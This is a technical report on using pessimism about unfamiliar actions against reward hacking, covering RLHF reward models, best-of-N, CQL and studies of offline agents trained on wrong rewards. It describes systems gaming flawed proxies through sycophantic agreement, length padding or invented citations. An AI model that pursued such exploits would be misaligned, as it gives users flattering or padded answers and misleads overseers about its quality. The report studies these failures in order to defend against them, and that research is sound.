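# Pessimism about unfamiliar actions as a defence against reward hacking

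## How optimizing a flawed reward leads to reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning system raises the score it is trained on without getting better at what its designers want, or while getting worse at it. Designers can seldom measure what they want directly, so they train the system on a measurable proxy, and a strong optimizer tends to find actions that the proxy overrates. Many of these are actions on which there is little data. Several methods therefore steer the system away from unfamiliar actions, often by giving an action a low estimated value when there is little evidence about it. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, this practice is called pessimism. Using it against reward hacking assumes that the exploits are among the unfamiliar actions, which may or may not be true in a given case.

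### An assistant and its two rewards

Suppose a company wants an assistant that answers health questions, and a user with the flu asks it how many days of antibiotics to take. Antibiotics do nothing against a virus, so a good response corrects the user's assumption. The assistant is a language model, and its *policy* assigns a probability to every response it might give to that prompt. The company first fine-tunes a general-purpose model on answers that people wrote. The result is the *reference policy* (some papers call it the base policy), and later training keeps the assistant's policy close to it.

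The *true reward* of a response is how well it serves the company's goal, here a correctly informed user. Nobody can compute it for every response, so the company samples pairs of responses from the reference policy, asks annotators which of the two is better, and fits a *reward model*, a second network that maps a prompt and a response to a single score. As Liu, Shi and Sun explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the usual assumption is that the chance of an annotator preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their underlying rewards, through the function 1/(1 + e^(−difference)). If one response's reward is higher by 1, the annotator has a 73% chance of preferring it. The reward model's score is the *proxy reward*.

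The company can use the score in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. *Best-of-N* leaves the weights unchanged, draws N responses from the model and returns the one with the highest score. Best-of-N makes the amount of optimization easy to vary. At N = 1 there is none, and each increase in N pushes the choice further into the upper tail of the scores. On school mathematics problems, Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found that accuracy first rose with N and then fell.

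Researchers define reward hacking differently. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) counts a proxy as hackable if moving from some policy to another raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Over the set of all policies, every proxy is hackable except in degenerate cases, such as a proxy that scores everything alike or one that already ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a narrower definition, under which a policy optimized for the proxy hacks it if the policy earns less true reward than the reference policy. By that definition, an assistant that never departs from its reference policy cannot reward hack, however bad the reference policy is. This report uses the term more broadly, to also include cases where the proxy rises but the true reward does not.

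### Why maximizing selects for error

The proxy reward of a response is its true reward plus an error, and a positive error means an overestimate. The errors may well average zero over all responses, but the response with the highest proxy reward will still tend to be overestimated, because a high sum is evidence of both a high true reward and a positive error. Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006, and *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The option with the highest estimate has at least as high an estimate as the truly best option and at most as high a true value, so its overestimate is at least as large. Which option is truly best does not depend on the errors, so if the estimates are unbiased, that option's overestimate averages zero. The average overestimate of the option with the highest estimate is therefore zero or more.

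How far the highest score overstates an action's true value depends on how noisy the estimates are and how many options compete. Suppose every action has a true value of zero, and its score has an independent, normally distributed error. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for ten familiar actions and 1 for a thousand unfamiliar ones. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives an average of 1.54 for the largest of ten standard normal draws, so the highest score among the familiar actions averages about 0.15. For a thousand draws, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) provides an approximation that gives 3.24. A maximizer that compares all 1,010 actions will almost always pick an unfamiliar one, with an estimated value of about 3.2 and a true value of zero.

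Most of that gap comes from the noise in the unfamiliar actions' scores, and little comes from the number of actions. Ten unfamiliar actions would produce an overestimate of 1.54, while a thousand familiar ones would produce only 0.32. Even a million unfamiliar actions would raise the overestimate only to about 4.9.

The example deliberately uses the worst case, in which the options have equal true values and the scores have no real differences to detect. With three options and errors of standard deviation 1, the average overestimate is 0.85 if the options are equally good, 0.22 if their true values are −1, 0 and 1, and almost zero once they are three apart. The overestimate also depends on whether the errors are independent. Smith and Winkler, whose pages Ben-Haim reproduces, point out that errors common to all the options shrink the effect, because raising every estimate by the same amount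 doesn't change the ranking. A reward model's errors on similar responses are surely correlated, so a thousand paraphrases are far from equivalent to a thousand independent draws. This is only partly reassuring, because an error shared by all long responses and no short ones consistently biases the choice towards long responses.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model can produce three responses to a prompt, with probabilities 49%, 49% and 2% and true acceptability 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy is 0.6 times acceptability plus 0.4 times a spurious score, and the rare response has a high enough spurious score to rank first. (Its spurious score must exceed that of the best response by more than 0.75.) In ordinary samples the proxy looks sound, because it ranks the two common responses correctly and the third rarely appears.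 Best-of-N sampling, however, keeps the draw with the highest proxy score, so it selects the rare response whenever that response is drawn. The chance of this is 18% at N = 10 and 87% at N = 100. Testing the reward model on typical outputs would have given little warning, so Liu and colleagues insist that the error that matters is the one on the response the optimizer chooses, whatever the average error.

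### Scarcity and misspecification

The errors in the two examples have different causes. In the first, the scores of unfamiliar actions are wrong because there is too little evidence about those actions, a problem we can call *scarcity*. More data on them would shrink the errors and, in the limit, remove them. The second is a case of *misspecification*, where part of the score measures the wrong thing even though data are plentiful. If annotators reliably reward the spurious quality, more comparisons will only make the estimate of its weight more precise.

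With the flu question, annotators could cause misspecification without intending to. Some believe that antibiotics help, and others prefer the response that supplies the number of days the user asked for. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this kind of case formally. When annotators lean towards responses that affirm the user's stance, the learned reward is higher for agreement, and both reinforcement learning and best-of-N can then amplify that agreement. It is less clear how strongly real annotators lean that way. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three public preference datasets and found that the preferred responses were only somewhat more validating on average, and that the largest margins were often where agreement was appropriate. Any error in the reward therefore seems limited to particular cases.

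Pessimism addresses errors caused by scarce data. In the worked example, subtracting four times the standard deviation of its error from each score lowers the best familiar action from 0.15 to about −0.25 and the best unfamiliar one from 3.24 to −0.76, so the maximizer now chooses a familiar action. Three standard deviations would not be enough, since the unfamiliar action would still lead by 0.24 to −0.15, and the penalty has to grow with the number of candidates. Now suppose there is an eleventh familiar action that is worse than all the others but that annotators consistently rate half a point above them. Its error has the same small standard deviation of 0.1 but is not centred on zero. After the penalty it scores about 0.1 and wins. Pessimism has ruled out the actions with noisy scores, but the maximizer now chooses an *in-distribution exploit*, a behaviour that the proxy overrates although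 the data cover it.

A similar problem arises in offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot gather more. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes two failures. In the first, a failure of *coverage*, the data include too little of the behaviour of the policy being evaluated. In the second, the data are adequate, but the algorithm chooses its value estimates from a class of functions that does not contain the correct one. According to the survey, pessimism does not protect against the second failure, because a systematic bias in a well-covered region does not show up as uncertainty. That failure can occur even with perfect reward labels, but the same reasoning applies when the labels are wrong, since a penalty based on uncertainty cannot correct for errors in estimates that appear certain.

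In practice, the two sources of error, misspecification and extrapolation, often occur together. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) recounts that human raters tend to prefer longer answers and that reward models learn this preference. This is misspecification, and it is present in ordinary data. Optimization then makes responses longer, until they may exceed any length the annotators compared, at which point the score is also an extrapolation. Pessimism can stop responses from growing beyond familiar lengths without correcting the reward model's learned preference for longer answers.

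*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that training may miss the optimal policy even with infinite data if the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly. Given unlimited comparisons between reference-policy responses, the reward model converges to the best available fit for those responses. Once training has changed the policy, the best fit for its new responses is generally different. Scarcity therefore depends on how much evidence there is near the action in question, and a dataset of any size can have none there.

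How much pessimism helps against misspecification is an open question, but it must help somewhat. A wrong reward does the most damage when an optimizer is free to pursue it anywhere, and pessimism limits that freedom by keeping the optimizer near familiar behaviour, whatever caused the error.

### Three senses of "unfamiliar"

An action is *out-of-distribution* if it is rare or absent in some stated distribution. The literature uses at least three such distributions. One is the reward model's training data, the responses that annotators compared. Another is the offline dataset, a fixed record of past actions and their results. A third is the outputs that the reference policy tends to produce.

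In the simplest pipeline, which Ackermann and colleagues describe, the company samples the responses for annotation from the reference policy, so the reward model's training data matches the policy's outputs. That match is easily lost. Many developers train on public preference data such as PRISM, which Liu and colleagues note contains responses from 21 different language models. A reward model fitted to PRISM is trained on many examples of styles that a particular reference policy almost never uses. Retraining the reward model has the same effect if later comparisons come from the updated policy, because they include responses that remain rare under the original reference policy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies pipelines that refit the reward model over several rounds and finds that the gap between proxy and true reward narrows, with the gains levelling off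 after about three rounds.

The same response to the flu question can count as familiar or unfamiliar, depending on which distribution a method uses. Suppose the company also has transcripts from a telephone line on which nurses often replied by asking whether a doctor had diagnosed a bacterial infection on top of the flu. That question is common in the offline dataset. If the written answers used for fine-tuning never ask anything back, the reference policy will hardly ever produce this question, and the annotators will hardly ever have compared it with anything. A method that uses the transcripts would not penalize the question, while a method that uses the reference policy or the annotators' comparisons would, although it may be the best response available.

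Yu and colleagues trace reward hacking to responses outside the reward model's training distribution. Because the data needed to measure this directly are unavailable, they measure unfamiliarity against fresh samples from the language model instead. This is reasonable where the two distributions overlap, but elsewhere a response that the language model produces often will be treated as familiar even if the reward model has no basis for scoring it.

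### An implicit defence and where it acts

A pessimistic penalty lowers the reward for responses that are far from ordinary behaviour. The designer supplies examples of that behaviour and a measure of distance from it, but doesn't have to specify hacks such as flattery, padding or invented citations. Yu and colleagues justify this approach on the grounds that representative good responses are fairly easy to collect, whereas a complete catalogue of possible hacks is out of reach. Other defences target specific faults. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement itself, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) retrains reward models on pairs of responses constructed to isolate particular biases. Such corrections work on both familiar and rare behaviour, but only for faults that someone has thought of. Pessimism can block exploits that nobody has thought of, provided they are unfamiliar,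 but it also blocks unfamiliar good responses because the penalty can't distinguish them from exploits.

Designers can introduce pessimism at four points. In offline reinforcement learning, they usually lower the *value estimate*, the total reward the agent predicts will follow an action, wherever data is sparse. They can instead change the *selection rule*. For example, a quantilizer draws at random from the highest-scoring fraction of the reference policy's actions instead of always taking the top one. A third option, standard for language models, is a *policy penalty*, which subtracts from the average reward a multiple of the distance between the trained policy and the reference policy. The usual distance is the KL divergence, the log-ratio of the trained policy's probabilities to the reference policy's, averaged over the trained policy and measured in nats. Finally, designers can correct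 each response's *reward score* by replacing r with r − λs, where s measures how unsure the reward model is and λ sets the strength of the correction.

Where pessimism is applied largely determines what "unfamiliar" means. It means unlike the offline dataset for lowered value estimates, unlike the reference policy's outputs for quantilizers and policy penalties, and is intended to mean unlike the reward model's training data for corrected scores. Yu and colleagues prefer corrected scores for best-of-N because a constraint on the whole distribution holds back every unusual response, including those that the reward model scores correctly. Their preference depends on having an uncertainty measure that is large where the reward model is wrong, which may be missing under misspecification.

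## Lower-bound value estimates in offline reinforcement learning

The theory of pessimism is most developed in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent cannot try an action to find out whether it overestimated the action's value. The agent learns from a fixed dataset of *transitions*, each of which records a state, the action taken there, the reward that followed and the next state. The rule that chose those actions is called the *behaviour policy*. It may be a human operator, an older controller or a mixture of several, and it serves as the reference policy here.

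### How overestimates spread

Most methods learn a function Q(s, a), the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. Each further step into the future counts for a little less, by a discount factor γ just below 1. To learn Q, the agent goes through the transitions and repeatedly applies the *Bellman update*, which moves Q(s, a) towards a target:

r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

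The reward r and the next state s′ come from the data, but the other term takes the maximum of the agent's own value estimates over every action available in s′, including actions that nobody took there. A neural network produces estimates for those actions too, and nothing in the data constrains them.

Suppose an episode passes through three states, only the last action earns a reward, and γ is 0.99. In the third state the data contain one action, worth 1, but the network happens to assign a value of 10 to an untried action. The maximum is then 10, so the target for the logged action in the second state becomes 9.9 instead of 0.99, and the target in the first state becomes 9.8. Although those two actions may each appear thousands of times in the dataset, more copies of them would not help, because the network would only fit the wrong targets more closely.

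Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called this *extrapolation error* and showed that it can severely harm learning. In one experiment, two agents learned to control a simulated hopping robot using the same algorithm and the same stream of data, but only one of them chose the actions that produced the data. The other performed far worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while those of the first stayed stable. In another experiment, an agent trained on a million transitions from an expert soon abandoned the expert's actions for others that its network overrated, and failed to learn the task. An agent that can act in its environment corrects such errors by trying the overrated action and recording a disappointing reward, but an offline agent can't do this, so its errors persist.

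### Pessimistic value iteration

Fujimoto and colleagues restricted the agent to actions resembling those in the data. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, leave every action available and lower the value estimates instead. Their method, pessimistic value iteration, applies to tasks of a fixed length H with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and works backward from the last step. For each state and action, it estimates the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, subtracts a penalty Γ(s, a), and clips the result to the range of totals still possible. The policy takes the action with the highest score, and that score becomes the state's value in the calculation for the step before. Because the method subtracts the penalty before taking the maximum at every step, an estimate poorly supported by the data loses its advantage before it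 can affect earlier steps.

The penalty only has to be, with high probability, at least as large as the error in the estimate for all states and actions at once. When there are few enough states and actions to count visits to each pair, a penalty proportional to 1/√n is enough, where n is the number of visits, because the error of an average shrinks at that rate as observations accumulate. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) uses a penalty of order H/√n, where H is the number of steps, because the total reward can be as large as H. Jin and colleagues subtract the same quantity that exploration algorithms often add to their estimates to draw the agent towards actions it has rarely tried.

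Suppose a pessimistic maximizer scores each action by its estimated value minus a penalty of 2/√n, where n is the number of visits to that action in the data. A familiar action with an estimate of 1.0 from 100 visits has a penalty of 0.2 and a score of 0.8. An unfamiliar action with an estimate of 1.4 from 4 visits has a penalty of 1.0 and a score of 0.4. The pessimistic maximizer chooses the familiar action, while an ordinary one would choose the unfamiliar action. The pessimistic choice may be a mistake, since the unfamiliar action could really be worth 1.4. If its average stayed at 1.4, the unfamiliar action would need 12 visits in total to score higher than the familiar one.

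### What the guarantee depends on

For a single decision, the argument behind the guarantee takes a few lines. Call an action's estimate minus its penalty its score. If the penalty is at least as large as the error, the score cannot exceed the true value, and it cannot fall below the true value by more than twice the penalty. The chosen action has a score at least as high as that of the best action. Therefore:

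true value of chosen action ≥ its score ≥ score of best action ≥ true value of best action − 2Γ(best action)

The bound on the agent's loss depends only on the best action's penalty. If the data contain 100 visits to the best action, the agent loses at most 0.4, no matter how many other actions there are or how rarely they were tried. Jin and colleagues prove that over a whole episode the *regret*, the shortfall from the optimal policy, is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the optimal policy's path.

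Earlier theory generally required *uniform coverage*, meaning that the data had to represent every state and action reasonably well. Real datasets rarely do. Under pessimism, the data need to cover only one good policy, and nobody has to know in advance which one. The chain of inequalities also holds if the best action is replaced with any other, so when the optimal policy is badly covered, the agent still does nearly as well as a slightly worse policy with good coverage. The agent can also beat the behaviour policy by a wide margin, because an operator who usually chooses badly but sometimes chooses well leaves enough records of the good choices for the agent to find them.

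No algorithm can do much better than this in the worst case. For any algorithm, Jin and colleagues construct a task and a dataset on which its regret matches their bound, up to a factor that depends on the task's length and the number of features describing it. Later work on the size of the penalty found that this factor can matter a great deal in practice.

### Conservative Q-learning

Visit counts are of little use when the states are camera images or joint angles, because almost every state occurs once. One could estimate the network's uncertainty instead, but Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, judged such estimates too unreliable for the purpose. Their method, usually shortened to CQL, needs neither counts nor uncertainty estimates. It trains the Q network to minimize

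α · [average over states of log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − average over the data of Q(s, a)] + ½ · average over the data of (Q(s, a) − target)²

The last term is the ordinary Bellman error. Inside the brackets, the first part is a smooth version of the maximum value over all actions, and minimizing it lowers whichever values are currently highest. The second part raises the values of the actions in the data. The constant α sets the strength of both.

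The effect is easiest to see in a table of values, with the learned policy supplying the actions to push down. Setting the derivative to zero shows that each update then gives

Q(s, a) = target − α · (π(a|s) / β(a|s) − 1)

where π(a|s) is the probability of the action under the learned policy and β(a|s) its frequency in the data. With α at 0.1, an action that the policy takes half the time and the data contain 5% of the time loses 0.9. An action that the policy takes 30% of the time and the data contain 60% of the time gains 0.05.

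CQL's lower bound applies to the average of Q over the learned policy's actions, not to each action. In each state in the dataset, this average is no higher than the policy's true value, with high probability and for a large enough α. Q may overestimate individual actions that are common in the data. Kumar and colleagues accept this because a version without the upward push bounds every action but is much more pessimistic. The required α shrinks as data accumulate. The proof for the case where Q is stored as a table assumes that every action has some probability in the data, and extensions cover linear models and a restricted class of neural networks. The practical algorithm also needs the policy to change slowly relative to Q, and Kumar and colleagues left a full analysis of deep networks to future work.

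The bound also does not cover states outside the data. Training never queries them, but a deployed agent may drift into one. In *Dealing with the Unknown* (2022), Li, Tang and colleagues therefore extended the penalty to unfamiliar states, so that the value function leads the agent back to familiar ones.

The lower bound held in experiments on three datasets for the hopping robot. CQL underestimated the actual return by 7 to 43 points, and the version that bounds the value of every action underestimated it by 23 to 157. Taking the lower of two networks' estimates, a common safeguard against overestimation, overestimated the return by millions of points on one dataset and by 26 trillion on another.

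In 2020, CQL scored far higher than earlier methods on some offline benchmarks. D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, scales scores so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. On a walking task with data from both an expert and a mediocre policy, CQL scored 98.7 and the best earlier method scored 11.3. The advantage was small or absent when a single policy had produced the data. With 1% of the usual Atari data, CQL scored 14,012 on Q*bert, compared with 384 for the next-best method, but with 10% of the data, older methods beat it on two of the five games.

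### Too much pessimism

A lower bound can be correct but too low to be useful. *Near-optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Representation* (2022) found this with pessimistic value iteration, whose original penalty grows with the length of the task and the number of features. A smaller penalty that accounts for how much outcomes vary performed better in simulation, by a margin that grew with the length of the task. Even this version outperformed methods without pessimism only when the dataset was large.

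Several variants of CQL try to apply pessimism only where it is needed. Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a high estimate for an unseen action does no harm if it stays below the estimate for the best action in the data. They train the estimates for unseen actions towards a value just below that level, and prove for the tabular case that the resulting policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy. *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* (Shimizu, Hong and colleagues, 2024) penalises only actions further than a set distance from the logged ones, on the grounds that neural networks interpolate well and extrapolate badly. This gives a tighter lower bound than CQL's, but it assumes that the estimates near the data are accurate.

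Work on milder conservatism continues. Chen and Chen (2025), in *Mildly Conservative Regularized Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, include a term for imitating the data in the Bellman update. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, update values from several consecutive logged steps at a time. This draws the estimates towards the value of the behaviour policy and reduces the need for an explicit penalty. Both papers report better D4RL results than earlier methods.

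CQL itself is no longer competitive. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) compared older algorithms while counting how many trial runs each needed for tuning. No algorithm did well on every dataset. The two strongest overall, ReBRAC and IQL, also stay close to the data. ReBRAC penalizes departures from the logged actions, and IQL imitates those actions but gives more weight to the better ones. Jackson and colleagues left CQL out of their unified implementation because its performance did not justify its complexity.

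Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, question whether a penalty is necessary at all. In their example, an agent chooses between two slot machines, but the data cover only the first, which pays out half the time. A heavily penalized agent plays the first machine forever, even if the second is much better. Their agent considers many models of the world that fit the data, tries the second machine after deployment, and keeps playing whichever pays more.

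Longer tasks need another way to control overestimates. Ni and colleagues simulate hundreds of steps in a learned model before relying on a Q estimate. With γ at 0.99, an estimate 256 steps ahead is discounted to under 8% of its value, so an error of 10 contributes less than 0.8. They stop a simulation when the model becomes more uncertain than it ever is on the data, so unfamiliarity still limits what the agent can learn from.

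Across twelve D4RL locomotion datasets, this agent averaged 80.1, compared with 61.6 for CQL and 83.6 for VIPO, the best conservative method. Adding a light penalty barely changed the agent's average, while the heaviest penalty reduced it to 57.4. On one hopping dataset, however, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. In maze tasks, the agent scored 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best conservative method that used a learned model. Ni and colleagues conclude that their approach suits poor datasets, in which good actions are scarce, and that conservative methods do better when the data are decent but narrow.

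These comparisons all assume that the reward is right. An agent that tries the second slot machine learns its value from the observed payout, and if that payout is a flawed proxy, the agent will settle on an exploit as readily as on a real improvement. Tuning relies on the same assumption. Jackson and colleagues point out that researchers commonly choose settings, including the strength of a penalty, by running the trained policies in the target environment. In a benchmark, those runs return the intended reward. A designer who can measure only the proxy would be using it to set the strength of a penalty meant to stop the agent from exploiting it.

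### A familiar action with the wrong label

Suppose the pessimistic agent choosing between the two actions also has a third, an exploit that appears 10,000 times in the data. A faulty reward function labels the exploit 1.5 each time, although it is really worth 0.2. Its penalty is 2/√10,000, or 0.02, so it scores 1.48. The agent chooses it over the familiar action, which scores 0.8, and the unfamiliar one, which scores 0.4.

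A stronger penalty makes the problem worse. If the designer replaces the 2 with 10, the exploit scores 1.4 and the familiar action 0, so the gap between them grows from 0.68 to 1.4. At the original strength, the exploit would beat the familiar action with only nine visits instead of 10,000. In a longer task, the label would also spread backward through the Bellman update and raise the value of every action that leads to the exploit. A penalty based on visits would do little to offset this increase for actions that are common.

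CQL favours the exploit even more. Kumar and colleagues prove that the method is equivalent to maximizing the estimated return minus α times the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes the policy for departing from the data. For a policy that always takes one action, the divergence is one divided by the action's share of the data, minus one. The exploit makes up 99% of these records, so the penalty for always taking it is about 0.01α. The penalty is about 100α for always taking the familiar action and about 2,500α for always taking the unfamiliar one. The milder method of Lyu and colleagues would not help either, since it only keeps the values of unseen actions below that of the best logged action, which by its label is the exploit.

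None of this contradicts the theorems. Jin and colleagues allow the data collector to choose actions in any way, even adversarially, but they assume that the logged rewards come from the reward function the agent is supposed to maximize. When the rewards come from a proxy, the guarantee applies to proxy reward. Here the exploit has the highest proxy reward, and with a penalty of 0.02 the bound guarantees that the agent's choice earns at most 0.04 less than the exploit by that measure. Better coverage of the exploit tightens the bound, so something else must explain why offline agents sometimes behave well despite wrong rewards.

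## Why offline agents can behave well under a wrong reward

An offline agent can sometimes learn a task from data whose reward labels contain no information about it. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set every reward to zero in a dataset from a simulated hopping robot and trained an agent on the result. It scored 94.0 on the D4RL scale, where an expert scores 100. The same algorithm scored 84.8 with the true reward, and the policy that had produced the data averaged 44.3. Good behaviour therefore does not show that an offline agent was trained on the right reward.

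Others had already noticed part of this effect. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) reported that agents trained with zero or constant rewards performed about as well as agents trained with the true rewards on many D4RL tasks. A later version of that work, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023), attributed the good results on expert data to imitation. When all rewards are zero, the algorithm in its main tests reduces to *behavioural cloning*, which copies the logged actions. But cloning scored only 53.3 on the hopper data, so imitation cannot explain a score of 94.0.

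### Training on zeros, noise and negated rewards

Li and colleagues used three wrong rewards: zero everywhere, a random number between 0 and 1 for each transition, and the true reward with its sign reversed. The hopper's true reward gives points for staying upright and for moving forward, so the negated reward penalizes both.

Fifteen of the datasets came from D4RL. They cover three simulated robots: a hopper, a two-legged walker (walker2d) and a two-legged runner (halfcheetah). Each robot has data from a random policy, a mediocre one, an expert, a mixture of the last two, and a "replay" of what an agent recorded while it was still learning. Another fifteen came from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a robot arm does tasks such as opening drawers and inserting pegs. The data for each task consists of 10 attempts by a scripted controller and 100 more with noise added to its actions.

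The experiments compared five algorithms. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic, and both evaluate a policy using an unfavourable value function that still roughly fits the data. CQL and IQL are popular in practice. The decision transformer predicts actions from a target return and has no explicit pessimism.

The study trained about 16,000 agents, roughly 7,000 of them for tuning. For every algorithm except the decision transformer, the researchers tried up to four levels of pessimism on each dataset and reward. They kept the level that performed best on the true task and retrained with ten new random seeds. The scores therefore show what pessimism can achieve when it is tuned on the true reward.

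| Dataset | Algorithm | Data average | True reward | Zeros | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mediocre | ATAC | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, replay | ATAC | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, mediocre | ATAC | 62.0 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d, mediocre | CQL | 62.0 | 81.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| Halfcheetah, mediocre | ATAC | 40.7 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
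| Halfcheetah, mediocre and expert | ATAC | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Halfcheetah, expert | ATAC | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On the mediocre hopper data, ATAC did well under every wrong reward, and its agents stayed upright for almost all of each 1,000-step episode. The policy that produced the data fell after 457 steps on average. The zero and random rewards don't favour staying upright, and the negated reward discourages it.

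### The lava and the key

A small grid world shows where the good behaviour comes from. An agent has 20 steps to reach a key. It earns 1 for reaching the key, loses 1 for touching lava, and loses 0.01 for any other step. After reaching the key, it can stay there without penalty. The dataset contains 100 identical episodes in which the agent takes the best route to the key and 400 identical episodes in which it touches the lava. The recording stops when the agent touches the lava, while the successful episodes run to the end.

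Behavioural cloning followed the more common route into the lava and earned −1.19. Li and colleagues compared it with pessimistic value iteration, using a count penalty of c/√n. Their only change to the method was to give any state without recorded actions a value below the lowest return they considered possible. This agent reached the key and earned 0.92, the best possible return, with the true reward and with all three wrong ones.

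The negated reward is the hardest case, because it gives +1 for touching lava and −1 for reaching the key. A successful episode totals −0.92. A lava episode receives +1 and then stops in a state with no recorded continuation, which has a value of −2 or lower, so its total is about −1. Pessimism widens the gap. For each remaining step, it subtracts another c from the value of the unrecorded continuation but at most 0.1c from the value of the successful route, which appears in 100 episodes. The agent goes to the key because the records of that route continue until the end of the episode.

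How the episodes were cut short therefore matters more than the rewards. Suppose the recording had stopped at the key and continued through the lava. Even with the true reward, the agent would value the route to the key at about −11, because 11 unrecorded steps would follow, and would choose the lava, valued at −1.19. Li and colleagues warn more generally that an offline agent may fail even with the right reward if the data favour the wrong behaviour. They add that relabelling the rewards may not easily correct social biases in a dataset.

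### Survival as a constraint

Li and colleagues call this tendency a *survival instinct*. A sufficiently pessimistic agent behaves as if it were maximizing the recorded reward under the constraint that it never leaves the data, now or later in the episode. Cloning lacks this constraint, so it takes actions that appear in the data even if they lead to the end of a truncated recording, as they do at the lava.

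The constraint follows because many pessimistic algorithms guarantee a good result under every reward function that matches the recorded one on the data, even if it is very low elsewhere. One such function subtracts a large penalty for each step outside the data. A policy that often left the data would do badly under this function, so the guarantee rules it out. In an episode of H steps with rewards between −1 and 1, the totals of any two policies differ by at most 2H, so a penalty of 2H + 1 for leaving exceeds any possible gain in recorded reward.

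Staying in the data helps only if the policies that do so are good ones. The study calls this condition *positive data bias*. Take a set of possible wrong rewards, and for each of them consider the policies that come close to solving the constrained problem. If all these policies fall short of the best policy by at most about ε in true reward, the data have a positive bias of 1/ε. The theorem then states that, with high probability,

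true value of best policy − true value of learned policy ≤ ε + O(ι)

where ι also bounds the chance that the agent leaves the data during an episode of fixed length. It shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows and the algorithm becomes more pessimistic.

The theorem assumes that the data cover the best policy, that the wrong rewards are bounded, and that the algorithm is pessimistic enough. For finitely many states and actions, the researchers prove that ATAC, PSPI and several other algorithms are pessimistic enough, but they do not prove this for CQL, IQL or the decision transformer. The result depends most on the assumption that ε is small. Since ε measures how bad the surviving policies can be, the theorem comes close to assuming its conclusion. It is still useful because it directs attention to how people collect data.

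Two common practices can make ε small. One is to record a near-optimal expert who always acts the same way in a given state, so that following the expert is the only way to stay within the data. An expert who occasionally takes bad actions doesn't provide the same protection, because those actions are also in the data. The other is to stop an episode when something goes wrong. This creates a *length bias*, in which longer recordings show better behaviour, even if no expert took part.

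From the theorem, Li and colleagues conclude that offline reinforcement learning is "doubly robust", meaning it can find a near-optimal policy if either the reward is correct or the data have a positive bias. They also claim that it is intrinsically safe when the data contain only safe states and some safe policy can stay within them. They tested the safety claim on 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, a benchmark that assigns costs to unsafe behaviour. After deleting every transition with a cost, they trained ATAC on the rest without any other safety measure. The resulting policy stayed within the cost limit on nine of the 16 datasets.

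### Where the protection fails

The halfcheetah has no length bias, because every episode lasts 1,000 steps whatever the robot does. On the mediocre data, ATAC stayed close to the data average with the wrong rewards but rose to 51.2 with the true reward. The failure was worse on the mixture of mediocre and expert data. Cloning, which simply imitates the data, scored 67.9, but with the negated reward ATAC scored 41.0, PSPI 42.2, CQL 42.4 and IQL 37.9, all close to the mediocre policy's average of 40.7. All four algorithms had apparently settled on the mediocre half of the data, which the negated reward favoured. On the expert data, which had no worse half, every wrong reward gave good results.

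Replay data come from many stages of an agent's training, so they show several ways to survive. On the hopper's replay data, the agent trained with PSPI stayed upright for all 1,000 steps under both the true reward and the negated one. It scored 101.4 with the true reward and 31.0 with the negated one, about what a hopper earns by standing still. The agent met the survival constraint in both cases, but the reward determined what it did while it survived.

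CQL failed almost completely with wrong rewards on the walker2d data, except on the expert dataset, where it scored about 108 with every reward. On the mixture of mediocre and expert data, its score fell from 109.3 with the true reward to 0.8 with zero rewards and 0.1 with random rewards. Using a larger network did not improve these results.

However, the wrong reward may not have caused this failure. The hopper and walker datasets mark a fall as *terminal*, meaning that nothing follows it. A pessimistic algorithm would then count a fallen robot as remaining in the data forever, which would make falling a way to survive. Li and colleagues therefore deleted the terminal transitions whenever they used a wrong reward. As a control, they also deleted them while keeping the true reward, and CQL's score on the mediocre walker data dropped from 81.4 to 2.1. They suspect that training becomes unstable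 without terminal signals.

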